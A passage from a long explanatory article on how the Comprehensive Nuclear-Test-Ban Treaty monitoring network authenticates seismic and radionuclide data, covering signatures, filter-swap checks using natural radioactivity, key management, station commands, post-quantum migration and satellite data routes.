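| Validation succeeded | The signature is valid |
| Validation failed | The signature is not valid |
| Unvalidated | The system has not checked the signature yet, or a key is missing or has expired |
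| N/A | The data arrived in a format that does not support signatures |

The system records a result for the whole frame and for each subframe, so a fault in one channel need not cast doubt on the other fourteen.

Unlike "failed" frames, "unvalidated" frames remain available for processing, and a maintainer may check them by hand later. This is sensible for ordinary mistakes, such as forgetting to renew a certificate, because a station should not drop out of the network over a missed deadline. The specification also requires a warning at least five days before a key expires.

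But a dishonest host could exploit the rule by letting its key expire and then sending altered data, which would be marked as unvalidated and processed along with everything else. An expired key can still be used to check signatures, so a maintainer who checked the frames could find that the signatures did not match. Until someone did, analysts would be working with unauthenticated data. A safer system would exclude unvalidated data from any finding that rested on a single station, or at least show the validation result prominently next to the waveform.

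The design has another weak point inside the IDC, which uses separate groups of computers to receive and process data. The receiving groups pass frames to one another, and if one group has already validated a frame, the next does not check it again. Someone inside the IDC could get past the automatic check by altering the frame between groups and leaving the recorded result unchanged. Rechecking the stored signature would expose the change, as would a check by an NDC that had received the original frame directly from the station.

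CTBTO based the next phase of replacing the software on this architecture. In this phase, its own staff integrate and test components from Sandia and develop others that only the IDC needs.

### At the sensor or in the central building?

An array's data can be signed either in the digitisers beside the sensors or in the building that houses the central computer. Many existing stations were easier to equip at the centre because a single token there can sign for the whole array, staff can reach it without driving to a dozen remote vaults, and the operator can keep its old digitisers. If the centre signs only whole frames, the overhead in the example falls from 640 bytes to 40.

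A signature does not protect data from changes made before signing. Some versions of the Europa digitiser send data by radio, optical fibre or a cable up to a couple of kilometres long. If the data are signed only at the far end, anyone who can tap into that link can replace the readings, and the token will sign the false ones. Anyone who controls the central computer can do the same. The false data would reach Vienna with a valid signature, and only a comparison with other stations could raise suspicion.

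Signing in the digitiser means that a distant government doesn't have to trust the link or the central computer. It also lets an analyst check one channel without the whole frame. But the operator has to look after more tokens and keys, often at unstaffed sites with bad weather. *Data surety demonstrations* (1998) reports that Sandia showed early on that hardware signing could work in both old and new installations, so the choice depended largely on cost and convenience. For a treaty under which the host may be the adversary, the digitiser is the better place to sign. A frame signature from the centre is also useful because it shows which channels the station sent together.

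A digitiser that signs its own data may still pass those data unsigned between its internal parts. In the authenticated Europa, one module converts the voltage into numbers and sends them over a serial connection to a second module, which holds the token. The maintenance cable has a branch labelled "Internal Data", which carries the readings before the second module signs them. Reading this stream does no harm, but if an intruder found a way to write to it, the token would sign whatever came in. Both modules sit in the same box, so the security of the connection between them depends on the box and on the switch that reports when somebody opens it.

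The gap is wider in equipment that converts data from other formats. Güralp's converter runs on a Linux computer and can turn readings from any source the computer supports into signed CD-1.1 subframes. A valid signature shows only that the data passed through the computer that uses the card, although the company says it ensures that they came from a specific digitiser. An administrator who connected a different source, such as a file of old readings with new time stamps, might be able to get it signed as live data. Putting the token next to the circuit that converts the voltage, with no general-purpose computer in between, would prevent this. The cable from the seismometer to the digitiser would still carry an unsigned voltage, because there are no numbers to sign until the digitiser produces them.

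## How are radionuclide measurements authenticated when the evidence is a physical filter?

A radionuclide station takes about three days to produce a signed measurement because it must first collect particles from the air, whereas a seismic station signs its readings within seconds of the ground moving. A pump forces air for about 24 hours through a filter, which retains more than 85% of the particles that reach it, according to CTBTO. The filter then rests for up to 24 hours while short-lived natural radioactivity dies away. A detector then counts the gamma rays from the filter for at least 20 hours. Each radioactive substance emits gamma rays of characteristic energies, so the resulting *gamma spectrum* shows which substances are on the filter and how much of each. A station sends one such spectrum a day, according to CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis*.

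Resting the filter before measuring it matters because the decay products of radon, a natural radioactive gas, can hide the traces of an explosion. McKinnon, Bowyer and colleagues (1998), in *Environmental measurements with a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty radionuclide particulate monitor*, counted one air sample several times. The background at the energy where barium-140, a product of nuclear fission, would appear fell from 109 counts per channel in the fresh sample to 51 after one hour and 29 after four.

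Noble gas stations monitor the air for radioactive xenon, which passes through a filter. They separate the xenon from the air chemically and measure its radiation, and a laboratory can measure the same gas again later. Like the filter stations, they send their data in messages rather than a continuous stream.

### Signing the message

The messages travel as email. SAIC's *Formats and Protocols for Messages* (2000), a manual that an American contractor wrote for the IDC, describes how to sign them without changing their contents. The sender puts the message, the signature and usually the sender's certificate in a standard electronic envelope. If another centre forwards the message, it can put the signed message in a second envelope and sign that too, which leaves the station's signature intact.

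The envelope follows S/MIME, a common standard for secure email. Crawford and Chadwick explain the choice in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, a case study of an unnamed monitoring organisation whose system matches CTBTO's, including its 40-byte signatures. S/MIME was the most widely used standard at the time, but the version they adopted had an agreed label for RSA signatures and not for DSA ones. Several governments insisted on DSA because they worried about exporting encryption technology, and DSA keys can sign but not encrypt. The contractors therefore had to agree on an adaptation, and they built it partly from the open-source OpenSSL software.

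Radionuclide stations now use a program called RSSI. In April 2026, CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* taught operators to use it to generate keys, request certificates and install them.

In 1999, Sandia tested signed messages on the Radionuclide Aerosol Sampler/Analyzer (RASA), a machine that collects, rests and measures its filters without an operator. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, had developed the RASA. According to *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999), the engineers equipped the RASA with a FORTEZZA card, a plug-in security device developed for the US government, to sign messages containing radionuclide data. A data centre received the messages and verified the signatures.

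The engineers also authenticated the commands that the data centre sent to the RASA and the RASA's responses. These travelled over a network connection instead of by email, so they needed a separate procedure. One command made the RASA replace its key pair, and the data centre then retrieved the new public key.

The demonstration showed how to protect the message, but a signature cannot stop someone from swapping the filter before it is measured. The detector counts gamma rays from whatever is in front of it, so if someone replaces a contaminated filter with a clean one, the station will measure the clean filter correctly and put a valid signature on the result.

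### One filter at a manual station

At a manual station, an operator changes the filter every day. CTBTO invited the operators of 39 such stations, nearly half of the planned 80, to its October 2025 course, *Technical Training for Station Operators of Manual Radionuclide Stations*. The 39 stations are in places as far apart as Beijing and Tristan da Cunha in the South Atlantic.

*The radionuclide monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organisation*, by Matthews and Schulze, reproduces the IDC's report on one filter from New Zealand. The table combines the times in that report with the usual routine at a manual station.

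| Stage | Time | Does a person handle the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator labels a clean filter and loads it into the sampler | Before 20:22 on 30 December 2000 | Yes |
| The sampler draws air through it | Until 20:16 on 31 December | No |
| The operator removes it, presses it into a disc 70 mm across and stores it | After 20:16 on 31 December | Yes |
| The filter rests | About 24.6 hours in all | No, but it sits in a cabinet that people can open |
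| The operator puts it in the detector | Before 20:51 on 1 January 2001 | Yes |
| The detector counts gamma rays | Until 20:11 on 2 January | No |
| The station signs and sends the spectrum, and the operator puts the filter into storage | After 20:11 on 2 January | Yes |
| The operator packs it for a laboratory, if the Secretariat asks for it | Later | Yes |

The best time to substitute a fake filter is after collection ends and before counting starts. By then the real filter contains any evidence of a test, but no instrument has recorded it, and the operator has legitimate reasons to handle the filter.

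### Natural radioactivity as a clock

The working group that drew up the authentication requirements in 1997 knew that signatures would not be enough to authenticate filter measurements, so its appendix on authentication also calls for the IDC to analyse how the natural radioactivity on each filter decays.

Two natural substances are especially useful. Lead-212, which forms from thorium in the ground, has a half-life of 10.64 hours, so half of it disappears in that time. Beryllium-7, which cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere, has a half-life of 53.3 days. The share of a substance that remains after a time *t* is

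(1/2)^(*t* / half-life).

For the New Zealand filter, this gives:

| Time since collection ended | Lead-212 remaining | Beryllium-7 remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6 hours, when the count began | 20% | 99% |
| 47.9 hours, when the count ended | 4.4% | 97% |
| 8 days | 0.0004% | 90% |

If the operator had instead measured a clean filter saved from the week before, about eight days old, the spectrum would have shown a plausible amount of beryllium-7 but practically no lead-212. Hiding thorium-bearing material next to the filter would not disguise the swap, because thorium keeps producing new lead-212 and the signal would stay steady when it should fall by nearly four-fifths during the count.

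The amount of radioactivity on a filter depends on the weather, but the half-lives do not, so comparing two measurements of the same filter, taken hours apart, is more reliable than checking whether one measurement looks normal. McKinnon and colleagues, for example, recorded far less radioactivity than usual on a rainy day. The 1997 station specifications set the minimum count at 20 hours, which leaves manual stations some time each day for what the CTBTO Preparatory Commission calls "authentication measurements". A short count of the fresh filter would be a good use of that time.

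A host state could defeat the check by running a second sampler upwind of the test. Its filter would have the right age and natural radioactivity, but no debris. The host would need to set up the second sampler before the debris arrived and swap the filters without leaving a suspicious record.

The check hardly works at noble gas stations, because separating the xenon removes the radon and its decay products. The amount of stable xenon in the sample gives some reassurance instead. Air contains about 87 parts per billion of it, so the amount should match the reported volume of air sampled.

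The 1997 appendix warns that a cheat could also keep a station from detecting fission products by raising the natural background radioactivity near it. McKinnon and colleagues estimated that the smallest concentration of a fission product a machine can detect might rise from 20 to 50 microbecquerels per cubic metre of air within a week, just because the radon level had changed. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay a second.) A state could get a similar effect by releasing radon beside the air inlet, and everything in the signed report would still be true.

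The IDC can at least see when a station has become less sensitive, because each report gives the smallest concentration the measurement could have detected. For barium-140, the New Zealand filter's detection limit was 5.33 microbecquerels per cubic metre, below the allowed maximum of 30. A station that exceeded the maximum on the day of a suspected test would deserve a closer look, although the weather might be the cause.

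### Airflow, door switches and bar codes

A host could also reduce the airflow through the filter without touching the filter itself, so stations measure the airflow every ten minutes. The New Zealand sampler averaged 825.1 cubic metres an hour for 23.9 hours, which gives the 19,720 cubic metres in the report. The minimum is 500 cubic metres an hour, and a station sends an alert if the flow goes outside its set range. Airflow measurements cannot show whether the air came from outside or was clean air that someone piped into the inlet.

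Each sample has an identification number. In an example from SAIC, a filter at station 03 has the number 03200102241211, which begins with the station and the date and hour when collection started. The station's state-of-health messages report which numbered filter is in the sampler, which is resting and which is in the detector. This filter enters the sampler at 12:56 on 24 February 2001, begins its rest at 11:56 the next day and reaches the detector at 10:56 the day after. Three filters are always in progress, and a filter that skipped a stage or arrived late would show up in the log.

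At manual stations, operators track samples with bar codes. These prevent accidental mix-ups, but a bar code identifies only the label, so a dishonest operator can attach it to a different filter.

Switches on the doors, cabinets, sampler lid and detector shield provide a separate record. SAIC gives the example of a maintenance worker who comes to count the supplies. The worker opens the gate at 09:05:55 and the building door at 09:07:37. The filter storage cabinet then stays open for 7 minutes and 13 seconds, the decay cabinet for 2 minutes and 43 seconds, and the equipment cabinet for nearly 12 minutes. By 09:52:38 the worker has left and locked the gate.

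This log is consistent with an inventory, but it would look the same if the visitor had exchanged a filter in the decay cabinet. To tell the difference, the Secretariat would need something like a camera or a numbered seal on the filter itself. The example also includes a switch on the breaker box, which is not on the list of sensors that the IDC's software recognised at the time. The IDC would have kept the switch's records but not entered them in its database, where analysts would be more likely to notice them.

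### Measuring the filter again

Someone else can measure a physical filter again, which is an advantage over a recording of ground motion. Rozmaric, Nizamska and colleagues report in *Role of the Radionuclide Laboratories in the IMS Network* that certified laboratories analysed 4,587 particulate samples between January 2006 and July 2025. Of these, 3,700 were routine quality checks and 176 were "Level 5" samples, the highest alert category, in which a station has found several artificial radioactive substances at abnormal levels. Only five laboratories are certified for noble gases, and they analysed 149 samples between January 2019 and July 2025.

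Laboratories routinely check an average of about 190 filters a year, fewer than one in a hundred of the more than 26,000 that the 73 certified stations should produce. These checks are enough to find a badly calibrated detector. They would also deter a host from sending false spectra, provided the Secretariat chose the filters unpredictably and only after receiving the spectra.

Remeasuring a filter at a laboratory does not reveal a substitution if the host made it before the station's first count. The laboratory would receive the same substitute that the station had measured, and the two results would agree.

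The laboratories keep a *chain of custody*, a continuous record of who has had the sample, where it has been and what they did to it. Greenlaw and Sanderson, in *Radionuclide Laboratory Support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty International Monitoring System*, describe the procedure planned at the first US laboratory, in New York, in 2000:

1. The Secretariat or the IDC announces the sample in an authenticated message, and the laboratory agrees to accept it. Further messages confirm its dispatch and arrival.
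2. A guard calls the sample custodian, who checks the package for radiation, opens it and scans the bar code.
3. Staff press or melt the filter into a standard shape, or lock it away until they can. They need a personal key card to enter, and a computer records each entry.
4. The laboratory measures the filter for up to seven days and sends preliminary, intermediate and final reports.

This chain of custody began at the guard's desk on the fifth floor. Before that, the station operator and the carrier had held the filter, and the laboratory had to rely on their records.

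The measurement itself can help close this gap. Beryllium-7 decays so slowly that about 91% is left after a week, and the station had measured it on the New Zealand filter with an uncertainty of about 5%. If a laboratory found a clearly different amount after allowing for decay, either one of the measurements was wrong or the laboratory had a different filter. The laboratory could not repeat the lead-212 check, because almost none would be left.

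Laboratories are also more sensitive than stations. They must be able to detect 24 millibecquerels of barium-140 on a filter, which is equivalent to 2 microbecquerels per cubic metre for the minimum daily sample of 12,000 cubic metres of air. The corresponding figure for a station is 10 to 30. But the evidence decays during transport, and in a week a filter loses about a third of its barium-140 and more than 99% of its iodine-133, another fission product. A strongly contaminated filter may take longer to arrive, because it can exceed the limits for ordinary transport. *"Hot sample" transport exercise* (2015) describes a trial shipment made after the Fukushima accident exposed this problem.

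Some of the laboratories, too, are run by bodies with a stake in the results. The Russian Ministry of Defence runs Russia's, and the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads, runs the British one. The Secretariat inspects each laboratory every three years and tests it annually with prepared samples, and 95% of the results reported over the last ten years passed. These tests show that a laboratory is competent, but not that it would report honestly on a nuclear test by its own government. The Secretariat would do better to split a suspicious filter between two laboratories outside the host state and its close allies.

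### Manual or automated?

The RASA automates most of the filter handling. It moves each section of filter from the collecting position to the resting position after 24 hours, and wraps it around the detector a day later. Nobody has to touch the filter until after the station has sent the spectrum, so anyone who wanted to swap it before then would have to break into the machine.

Automation also makes the door switches more informative. At a manual station, somebody opens the sampler every day, so a dishonest operator can swap filters during a normal visit. At an automated station, an open panel is unusual, so the Secretariat can ask for an explanation and check it against the maintenance records.

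The drawback is poor reliability. *Engineering Upgrades to the Radionuclide Aerosol Sampler/Analyzer* (2013) reports that the RASA's results are perfectly uniform but that maintenance problems and downtime threaten its usefulness. Each breakdown interrupts the measurements and requires a technician to open the machine, which gives a host an excuse for missing data and a chance to tamper. The company Creare is developing a successor, RASA 2.0, which will collect particles with an electric field, according to Swanwick, Devoy and colleagues in *Ruggedized Electrostatic Radionuclide Aerosol Collection as Part of RASA 2.0*.

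If the host is under suspicion, an automated station is better as long as it runs reliably. A manual station can be just as sensitive and is often easier to repair, but its results depend on the honesty of whoever changes the filter.

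## Who controls the keys, and who may send commands to a station?

A digital signature is evidence that data came from a station only if the checker knows which public key belongs to that station. Suppose a forger wants to replace the four readings in the earlier example with the flattened ones, whose hash is 20, but doesn't have the station's private key. The forger can make a new key pair, with a private key of 27, a public key of 3 and a divisor of 55. Dividing 20²⁷ by 55 leaves a remainder of 15, which is the signature. The checker then divides 15³ by 55 and gets a remainder of 20, which matches the hash, so the check succeeds. Anyone who believes that the forger's public key belongs to the station will accept the false readings.

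A certificate guards against this. It contains the station's name, its public key and the dates between which the key is valid, and the certificate authority signs it with its own key. A government then needs a reliable copy of only one public key, the authority's, to check every station's certificate. But whoever controls the authority can certify a false key for any station in the network.

A 1997 Sandia concept by Craft set out requirements for managing the test-ban network's keys and proposed distributing trust much as commercial public key infrastructures do. Sandia demonstrated key management for both data and commands the following year.

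### A monitoring organisation whose members distrust one another

The unnamed organisation that Crawford and Chadwick studied had to build such a system. They describe the organisation as a monitor of environmental contaminants, but it resembles the CTBT system in much more than its use of signatures. It measures substances in the atmosphere and vibrations in the earth and oceans, and its data could be mistaken for evidence of military activity. The project began in early 1999. The Secretariat adopted the US Digital Signature Standard that same year, according to CTBTO's *Authentication with ECDSA and SmartCard-HSM*.

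The sources also point to the same supplier. Silicon Republic's *Baltimore in US e-government breakthrough* (2003) reports that the organisation chose Baltimore Technologies, whose certificate authority software was called UniCERT. CTBTO's *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services* (2026) invited companies to bid for a contract that includes taking over certificates issued by UniCERT.

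No member state was willing to let the organisation vouch for the data on its behalf. The designers therefore adopted the rule that no single person should control any part of the system on which trust depended. Combined with Sandia's 2014 description of the IMS, their plan gives a station key the following life:

1. A security token at the station generates the key pair and keeps the private key inside.
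2. A team of observers at the station watches this happen and checks the public key.
3. The observers send the public key to a key management centre in messages that they sign with their own keys.
4. Officers at the centre check the observers' signatures and other evidence that they were at the station. A minimum number of officers must approve the request.
5. The certificate authority issues the certificate.
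6. The centre publishes the certificate in a directory, where the IDC and NDCs can fetch it.
7. When the key nears the end of its life, the station generates a new pair and signs the new request with the old key.
8. If the key becomes untrustworthy earlier, the authority puts its certificate on a revocation list.

A standard certificate request contains the public key and a signature made with the matching private key, which proves that the requester has both. Some devices deep underground or on the seabed could not produce one. The observers read out the bare public key from these devices and vouched for it, and the designers adapted the software to accept keys submitted this way. The method worked in laboratory tests.

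Plans for renewing keys were less settled. The designers gave keys a life of at least five years and assumed better technology would exist by the time the keys expired. They planned for a station to keep signing with its old key until the new certificate arrived. A device with room for only one key pair would have to switch at once, and nobody could authenticate its data until the officers had approved the new key.

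### Why people approve the keys

The designers first considered sharing control mathematically, through *threshold cryptography*. In this method, several people each hold a share of a private key, and a minimum number of them can sign together without showing one another their shares.

In the earlier RSA example, the private key was 7, the divisor was 33 and the signature for the hash 8 was 2. Suppose the key is split between two officers, one holding the share 3 and the other 4. The first divides 8³ by 33 and gets a remainder of 17. The second divides 8⁴ by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Multiplying 17 by 4 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 2, the correct signature, although neither officer has used the number 7. More elaborate schemes let, for example, any three of five officers produce a signature.

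Eight American and European banks offered a precedent in April 1999 when they founded Identrus to let institutions trust one another's electronic transactions. CertCo, one of its original participants, had built a threshold system. Crawford and Chadwick's organisation found the threshold method too complicated for signing data at remote stations, but considered it for the certificate authority's signatures.

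It rejected this too, partly for security reasons. The cryptographer Susan Langford had shown in 1996 that in some schemes two colluding participants could forge signatures, however many people the scheme was supposed to require. In another attack, a dishonest participant could learn the whole key by influencing how it was created.

The other obstacle was that several governments insisted on DSA, which they preferred because it cannot encrypt, and nobody had yet produced a practical threshold version of it. The designers briefly considered using a threshold scheme for the certificates and DSA for the data, but they expected trouble from mixing algorithms.

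They settled on an administrative rule instead. The authority has an ordinary, undivided private key, and its software issues a certificate only after *m* of *n* officers have approved it. This is easier to build and explain, but an administrator who could use the authority's key directly would need no approvals. A sound threshold scheme would prevent this because there would be no complete key to misuse.

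### Three officers out of five

Suppose a certificate needs approval from three of five officers. At least three officers must collude to certify a false key. Three can also block a true one, because the remaining two cannot approve it alone. In general, if *m* of *n* officers must approve a certificate, *m* can certify a false key and *n* − *m* + 1 can block a true one.

The last column of the table assumes that each officer is unavailable on one day in ten, independently of the others.

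| Approvals required, out of five | Officers needed to certify a false key | Officers needed to block a true key | Chance that absences block a true key on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 41% |

Requiring all five approvals would give each officer's government a veto over every station's key. Requiring three of the five is a reasonable compromise if no government, together with its close allies, supplies more than two of the officers, because a bloc with three could meet the requirement alone.

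The officers also depend on the same evidence, because none of them saw the token generate the key. If the observers at the station lie or make a mistake, all five officers may approve a false key in good faith. A host state would probably find it easier to deceive or bribe a small team on its own territory than three officers in another country, so the observers need to come from different countries as well.

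### What the users thought

Around 2003, when Crawford and Chadwick were writing, a quarter to a third of the monitoring sites were sending signed data, and the signatures were working. The work had involved at least six contractors around the world. Some kept their source code secret but deposited a copy that the organisation could review.

Staff struggled with the idea of public-key cryptography, and the software was cumbersome. Checking the many DSA signatures from continuously transmitting stations also took considerable computing power. In interviews, users who understood the system were satisfied that it worked but disliked the burden. Those who understood it less well thought the burden outweighed the benefits. Surveys were still under way, so these impressions were not quantified.

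Such complaints matter for security because people who see no point in a procedure are more likely to take shortcuts. The designers expected human and technical errors to be perhaps a greater threat than deliberate attacks. They relied on the data centres to raise an alarm when a signature failed, and on member states' own centres to track failures independently, which made failures harder to hide.

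Crawford and Chadwick called the system a qualified success. They concluded that trust came mainly from the number of people, countries, stations and measurement techniques involved, all of which the organisation had before it began signing data. Their argument is good when applied to large explosions, which many stations detect, but weaker for a small test that only one station records clearly. In that case, a single false certificate could determine what governments believe about the test.

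### Commands to a station

The Secretariat also needs to send instructions to stations, and an intruder who could impersonate the Secretariat might do more damage than one who tampered with data on their way to Vienna. The station would still be signing what it had really recorded, so the signatures would remain valid. Sandia National Laboratories listed the core commands in 2014, and the table adds how an intruder might misuse each one.

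| Command | Normal purpose | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate a sensor | Check its response to a known signal | Mask an explosion, or give analysts a reason to ignore the recording |
| Measure the detector's background or a blank filter | Check a radionuclide detector without a sample | Occupy the detector while short-lived evidence decays |
| Change the signing key | Replace an old or suspect key | Make the data impossible to authenticate |

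A remote session, in which someone logs in to the station's computer from elsewhere, is even more dangerous because an intruder could change any setting the computer controls. Sandia required the station to authenticate every remote command, including remote sessions. In 1996, Draelos had also advised stations to limit their network services, which gives intruders fewer ways in.

The CTBTO Preparatory Commission's 1997 requirements allowed both the IDC and host countries to send commands. Every command was to be signed and copied to the IDC, so that a host could not secretly order a calibration from its capital. At auxiliary seismic stations that also serve national purposes, the Secretariat was to have priority in sending commands. However, an operator at the station may be able to do the same things without sending a command.

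A command typically travels as a signed email. The station checks the signature, carries out the instruction and returns a response. CD-1.1 also has frames for commands, which can use the same connection as waveform data. Either way, the signed part needs a date or serial number so that no one can, for example, replay an old calibration command on the day of a nuclear test.

A station must also check that whoever sends a command is authorised to do so. When a member of the Secretariat's staff leaves and the authority revokes that person's certificate, a station that looks up certificates in Vienna will reject the person's commands at once, but one that relies on a list stored on site may accept them until somebody updates the list. Crawford and Chadwick's organisation wanted all stations to check certificates over the network eventually, but some lacked the equipment.

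The organisation also planned to require several people to issue the same command, but had not yet implemented this when the paper was written. One person could therefore command a station, although certifying its key took several people. The designers limited the damage one person could do by restricting access to the command system and authorising each person for only a minority of the sites. That may be enough for routine calibrations, but a key change or a remote session should require at least two signatures, because a mistake or a corrupt official could put a station out of use until somebody visited it.

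### Who makes the keys now

Station operators now generate the keys themselves, as CTBTO taught them in its April 2026 training course. At waveform stations, they do this with a program called SSI or the software of particular digitisers from Güralp, Nanometrics and Kinemetrics. Operators request certificates through CTBTO's online PKI portal and can practise first on a separate CTBTO test site.

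Governments nominate these operators through their diplomatic missions in Vienna, so the people who generate a station's keys may work for the state that the station monitors. A token can stop them from copying its private key, but a certificate request doesn't prove that the key is in the token. A dishonest operator could generate another key pair on a laptop and request a certificate for that instead. Some tokens can sign a statement that they generated a key internally, which would help if the authority checked it. Otherwise, the network still needs outside witnesses.

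CTBTO is also replacing the central system. Its tender of 30 April 2026 covers a new certificate authority, the transfer of the UniCERT certificates and the shutdown of the old system. The tender also includes hardware security modules, protected devices that can hold the authority's private key and make it much harder for an administrator to copy. CTBTO extended the bid deadline twice, to 15 June, according to *Deadline Extension No. 2 and Clarifications No. 2 to RFP 2025-0057/MOGAPI* (2026). The draft contract issued in April gave the winner until 31 October to install the new system, a tight schedule for equipment that every station depends on.

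The contractor would then support the system until the end of 2031, with possible extensions to the end of 2034, and respond to incidents at any hour. Only companies from signatory states may take part, but a private company subject to one government's laws would still help manage the keys that all signatories rely on. The approval rules should therefore apply to the contractor's administrators as well as the Secretariat's officers.

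### Replacing an ageing algorithm

After SHA-1 and the stations' 1,024-bit DSA keys became too weak, the Secretariat proposed moving to ECDSA in stages. CTBTO updated the SSI software, and the stations' existing tokens could support ECDSA after a software or firmware update. In 2023 NIST, the US standards agency, withdrew its approval of DSA for new signatures but still allows its use to verify old ones.

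The next replacement will be harder. A quantum computer could break ECDSA, so governments and companies are preparing to use *post-quantum* signatures, which rest on mathematical problems that a quantum computer is not expected to solve. NIST published its first standards for them in 2024 and proposed the same year to disallow ECDSA after 2035. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, now describes post-quantum cryptography as mature. In June 2026 the US Defense Information Systems Agency announced a contract change that includes post-quantum certificate authority software, according to Govly's *DISA PKI Modernization Task Order Modification for PQC Migration* (2026).

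The CTBTO gave its technical requirements only to bidders who signed a non-disclosure agreement. The public price schedule has no separate item for post-quantum signatures, but the new system may have to issue certificates for them before the contract ends.

Size is a serious problem for the stations. The smallest version of ML-DSA, the main NIST standard, has signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA. The 15-channel array in the earlier example produces 18,000 bytes of readings every ten seconds and sends 16 signatures with them. With ML-DSA, the signatures would take up

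16 × 2,420 = 38,720 bytes,

more than twice as much as the readings. They would need about 31,000 bits a second on the satellite link.

Longer frames would spread each signature over more data, but the 1997 specifications limit frames of ordinary seismic data to ten seconds. A central computer could instead hash each channel separately and sign the list of 15 hashes once. At 32 bytes per hash, this would take 2,900 bytes, or 16% of the readings, and an analyst could still check one channel without the others. But signing would then move from the digitisers to the central building, leaving the links between them unprotected. A digitiser that records three channels could use the same method for its own data, which would save less but keep the signature close to the sensor.

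*Hash-based signatures* are another option. Their security relies only on a hash function, which cryptographers understand well. IETF's *HSS and XMSS for X.509* (2024) explains that they suit equipment that needs a new scheme soon, will last for many years and would be impractical to change later. A hydrophone on the seabed fits that description. But these schemes use one-time keys from a limited supply, and using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures. A common type of XMSS key allows about a million signatures, which would last one channel only 121 days at one signature every ten seconds. Larger versions exist, but the device must still keep track of which one-time keys it has used, even after a power cut. The scheme is better suited to the certificate authority, which signs far less often.

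According to Wikipedia's *Post-quantum cryptography*, migration to quantum-resistant algorithms is urgent if the time for which data must stay secure, plus the time needed to migrate, exceeds the time until a quantum computer can break the old algorithm. If test-ban records must remain credible for 20 years and replacing the equipment takes ten, migration is already urgent if such a computer is less than 30 years away.

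### Keeping old recordings credible

Test-ban recordings may matter long after the keys used to sign them have expired, for example if a government later disputes what happened on a given day. If someone can calculate the old private key by then, they can backdate and sign a false recording. Both the forgery and the genuine recording would then have valid signatures.

The 1,024-bit DSA keys are a greater worry here than SHA-1. The 2017 attack on SHA-1 created two files with the same hash together, which is much easier than creating a false file that matches an existing recording. But an attacker who calculated a private DSA key could use it to sign any file.

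The archive can protect old recordings by adding new signatures while the old ones are still trustworthy. It hashes each recording together with its signature and certificate, then has an independent service sign the hash and the current time using a newer algorithm. Years later, a checker can see that the recording existed before anyone could have forged its original signature. The archive has to repeat this before each new algorithm becomes weak.

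The archive can protect a year of a station's frames with one new signature. A station sends about 3.2 million ten-second frames a year. The archive can hash them in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until a single hash represents the whole year, then sign that hash. To prove that a given frame was among them, the archive needs to supply only 22 other hashes, or 704 bytes.

It must also keep old revocation lists. DOE's *Public Key Cryptography and Key Management* (2000) defines such a list as covering revoked certificates that have not yet expired. Suppose somebody stole a station's token in 2020, the authority revoked its certificate a month later, and the certificate expired in 2022. An investigator who consulted only the 2026 list would not see the revocation and might trust a recording the thief had signed. The archived list would show when the authority revoked the certificate,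 though investigators would still have to establish when the theft happened.

A dishonest insider in Vienna might try to get a false recording into the archive before it received its new signature. Copies at NDCs would expose this if they include the original signed frames. If several rival governments each time-stamped their own copies, a forger would have to corrupt all those archives to rewrite the record unnoticed.

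## How do the data travel from a remote station to Vienna and on to member states?

Most station data reach Vienna by satellite over the Global Communications Infrastructure (GCI). The network connects 273 sites, according to *The Commission's Global Communications Infrastructure IV* (2025), CTBTO's call for expressions of interest from companies in running the next version. In *Challenges of building a cost-effective, resilient and secure network in Today's world*, Mfondoum, Macauley and colleagues (2025) count more than 600 links in over 100 countries, presumably because one site can have several.

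CTBTO's *One hundredth satellite earth station installed in IMS* (2008) describes the usual route:

1. The station passes its data to a small satellite dish on the site, known as a VSAT (very small aperture terminal).
2. The dish transmits them to a geostationary satellite, which circles the Earth once a day, 36,000 kilometres above the equator, and so stays over the same spot.
3. The satellite relays them to a hub on the ground that serves many dishes.
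4. A land line takes them from the hub to the IDC.

The IDC sends raw data and its own bulletins over the same network to NDCs, many of which have dishes too. A radio signal travels at least 72,000 kilometres up to the satellite and back down, which takes about a quarter of a second. A request from Vienna and the station's reply therefore take about half a second. This delay makes remote work on a station's computer sluggish but doesn't affect the recordings.

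### Which routes pass through national equipment?

A dish needs little more than electricity and a clear view of the satellite, so it suits islands and deserts. It doesn't work at the South Pole, where satellites over the equator are below the horizon. CTBTO's *Communicating with the South Pole* explains how the seismic station there, AS114, sends its data without them. The US National Science Foundation operated two old satellites whose tilted orbits took them far enough south to be visible from the Pole for a combined 12 hours a day. In February 2007, engineers added a connection for the other 12 hours through Iridium, a group of 66 satellites that fly over the poles at a height of 780 kilometres. In 2025, CTBTO asked suppliers for quotes to replace its communications equipment for AS114 and two other Antarctic stations.

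The table compares the routes that station data can take.

| Route | National equipment on the way |
|---|---|
| Direct satellite link | The station itself, up to the GCI equipment |
| Internet tunnel | The station, then local internet companies |
| Ten national subnetworks | Links from several stations to a hub that the member state runs, sometimes at its NDC |
| Six Antarctic links | American, Australian or German networks, with hubs in Denver, Canberra and Bremerhaven |

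Every data route starts on the host state's premises. CTBTO has no staff at the remote sites, so it relies on local contacts to inspect the Global Communications Infrastructure (GCI) equipment, restart it or replace a part. These people help out of goodwill and may have to travel to an unstaffed station. Some sensors also send their data over radio or satellite links that CTBTO classes as untrusted. The host state can cut the power and decides whether to license the satellite dish. Even in the United States, CTBTO had to apply for licences to cover its satellite equipment.

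A subnetwork gives the state more control, because one national hub handles the data from several stations and its operator could delay or discard all of that data at once. At the South Pole, the station, the satellite links and the Denver hub have all been under American control, so nobody else handles the recordings until they leave Denver. In both cases, the operator could not alter the readings without invalidating their signatures, if the station had signed them before they reached the hub.

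### What does encryption add to a signature?

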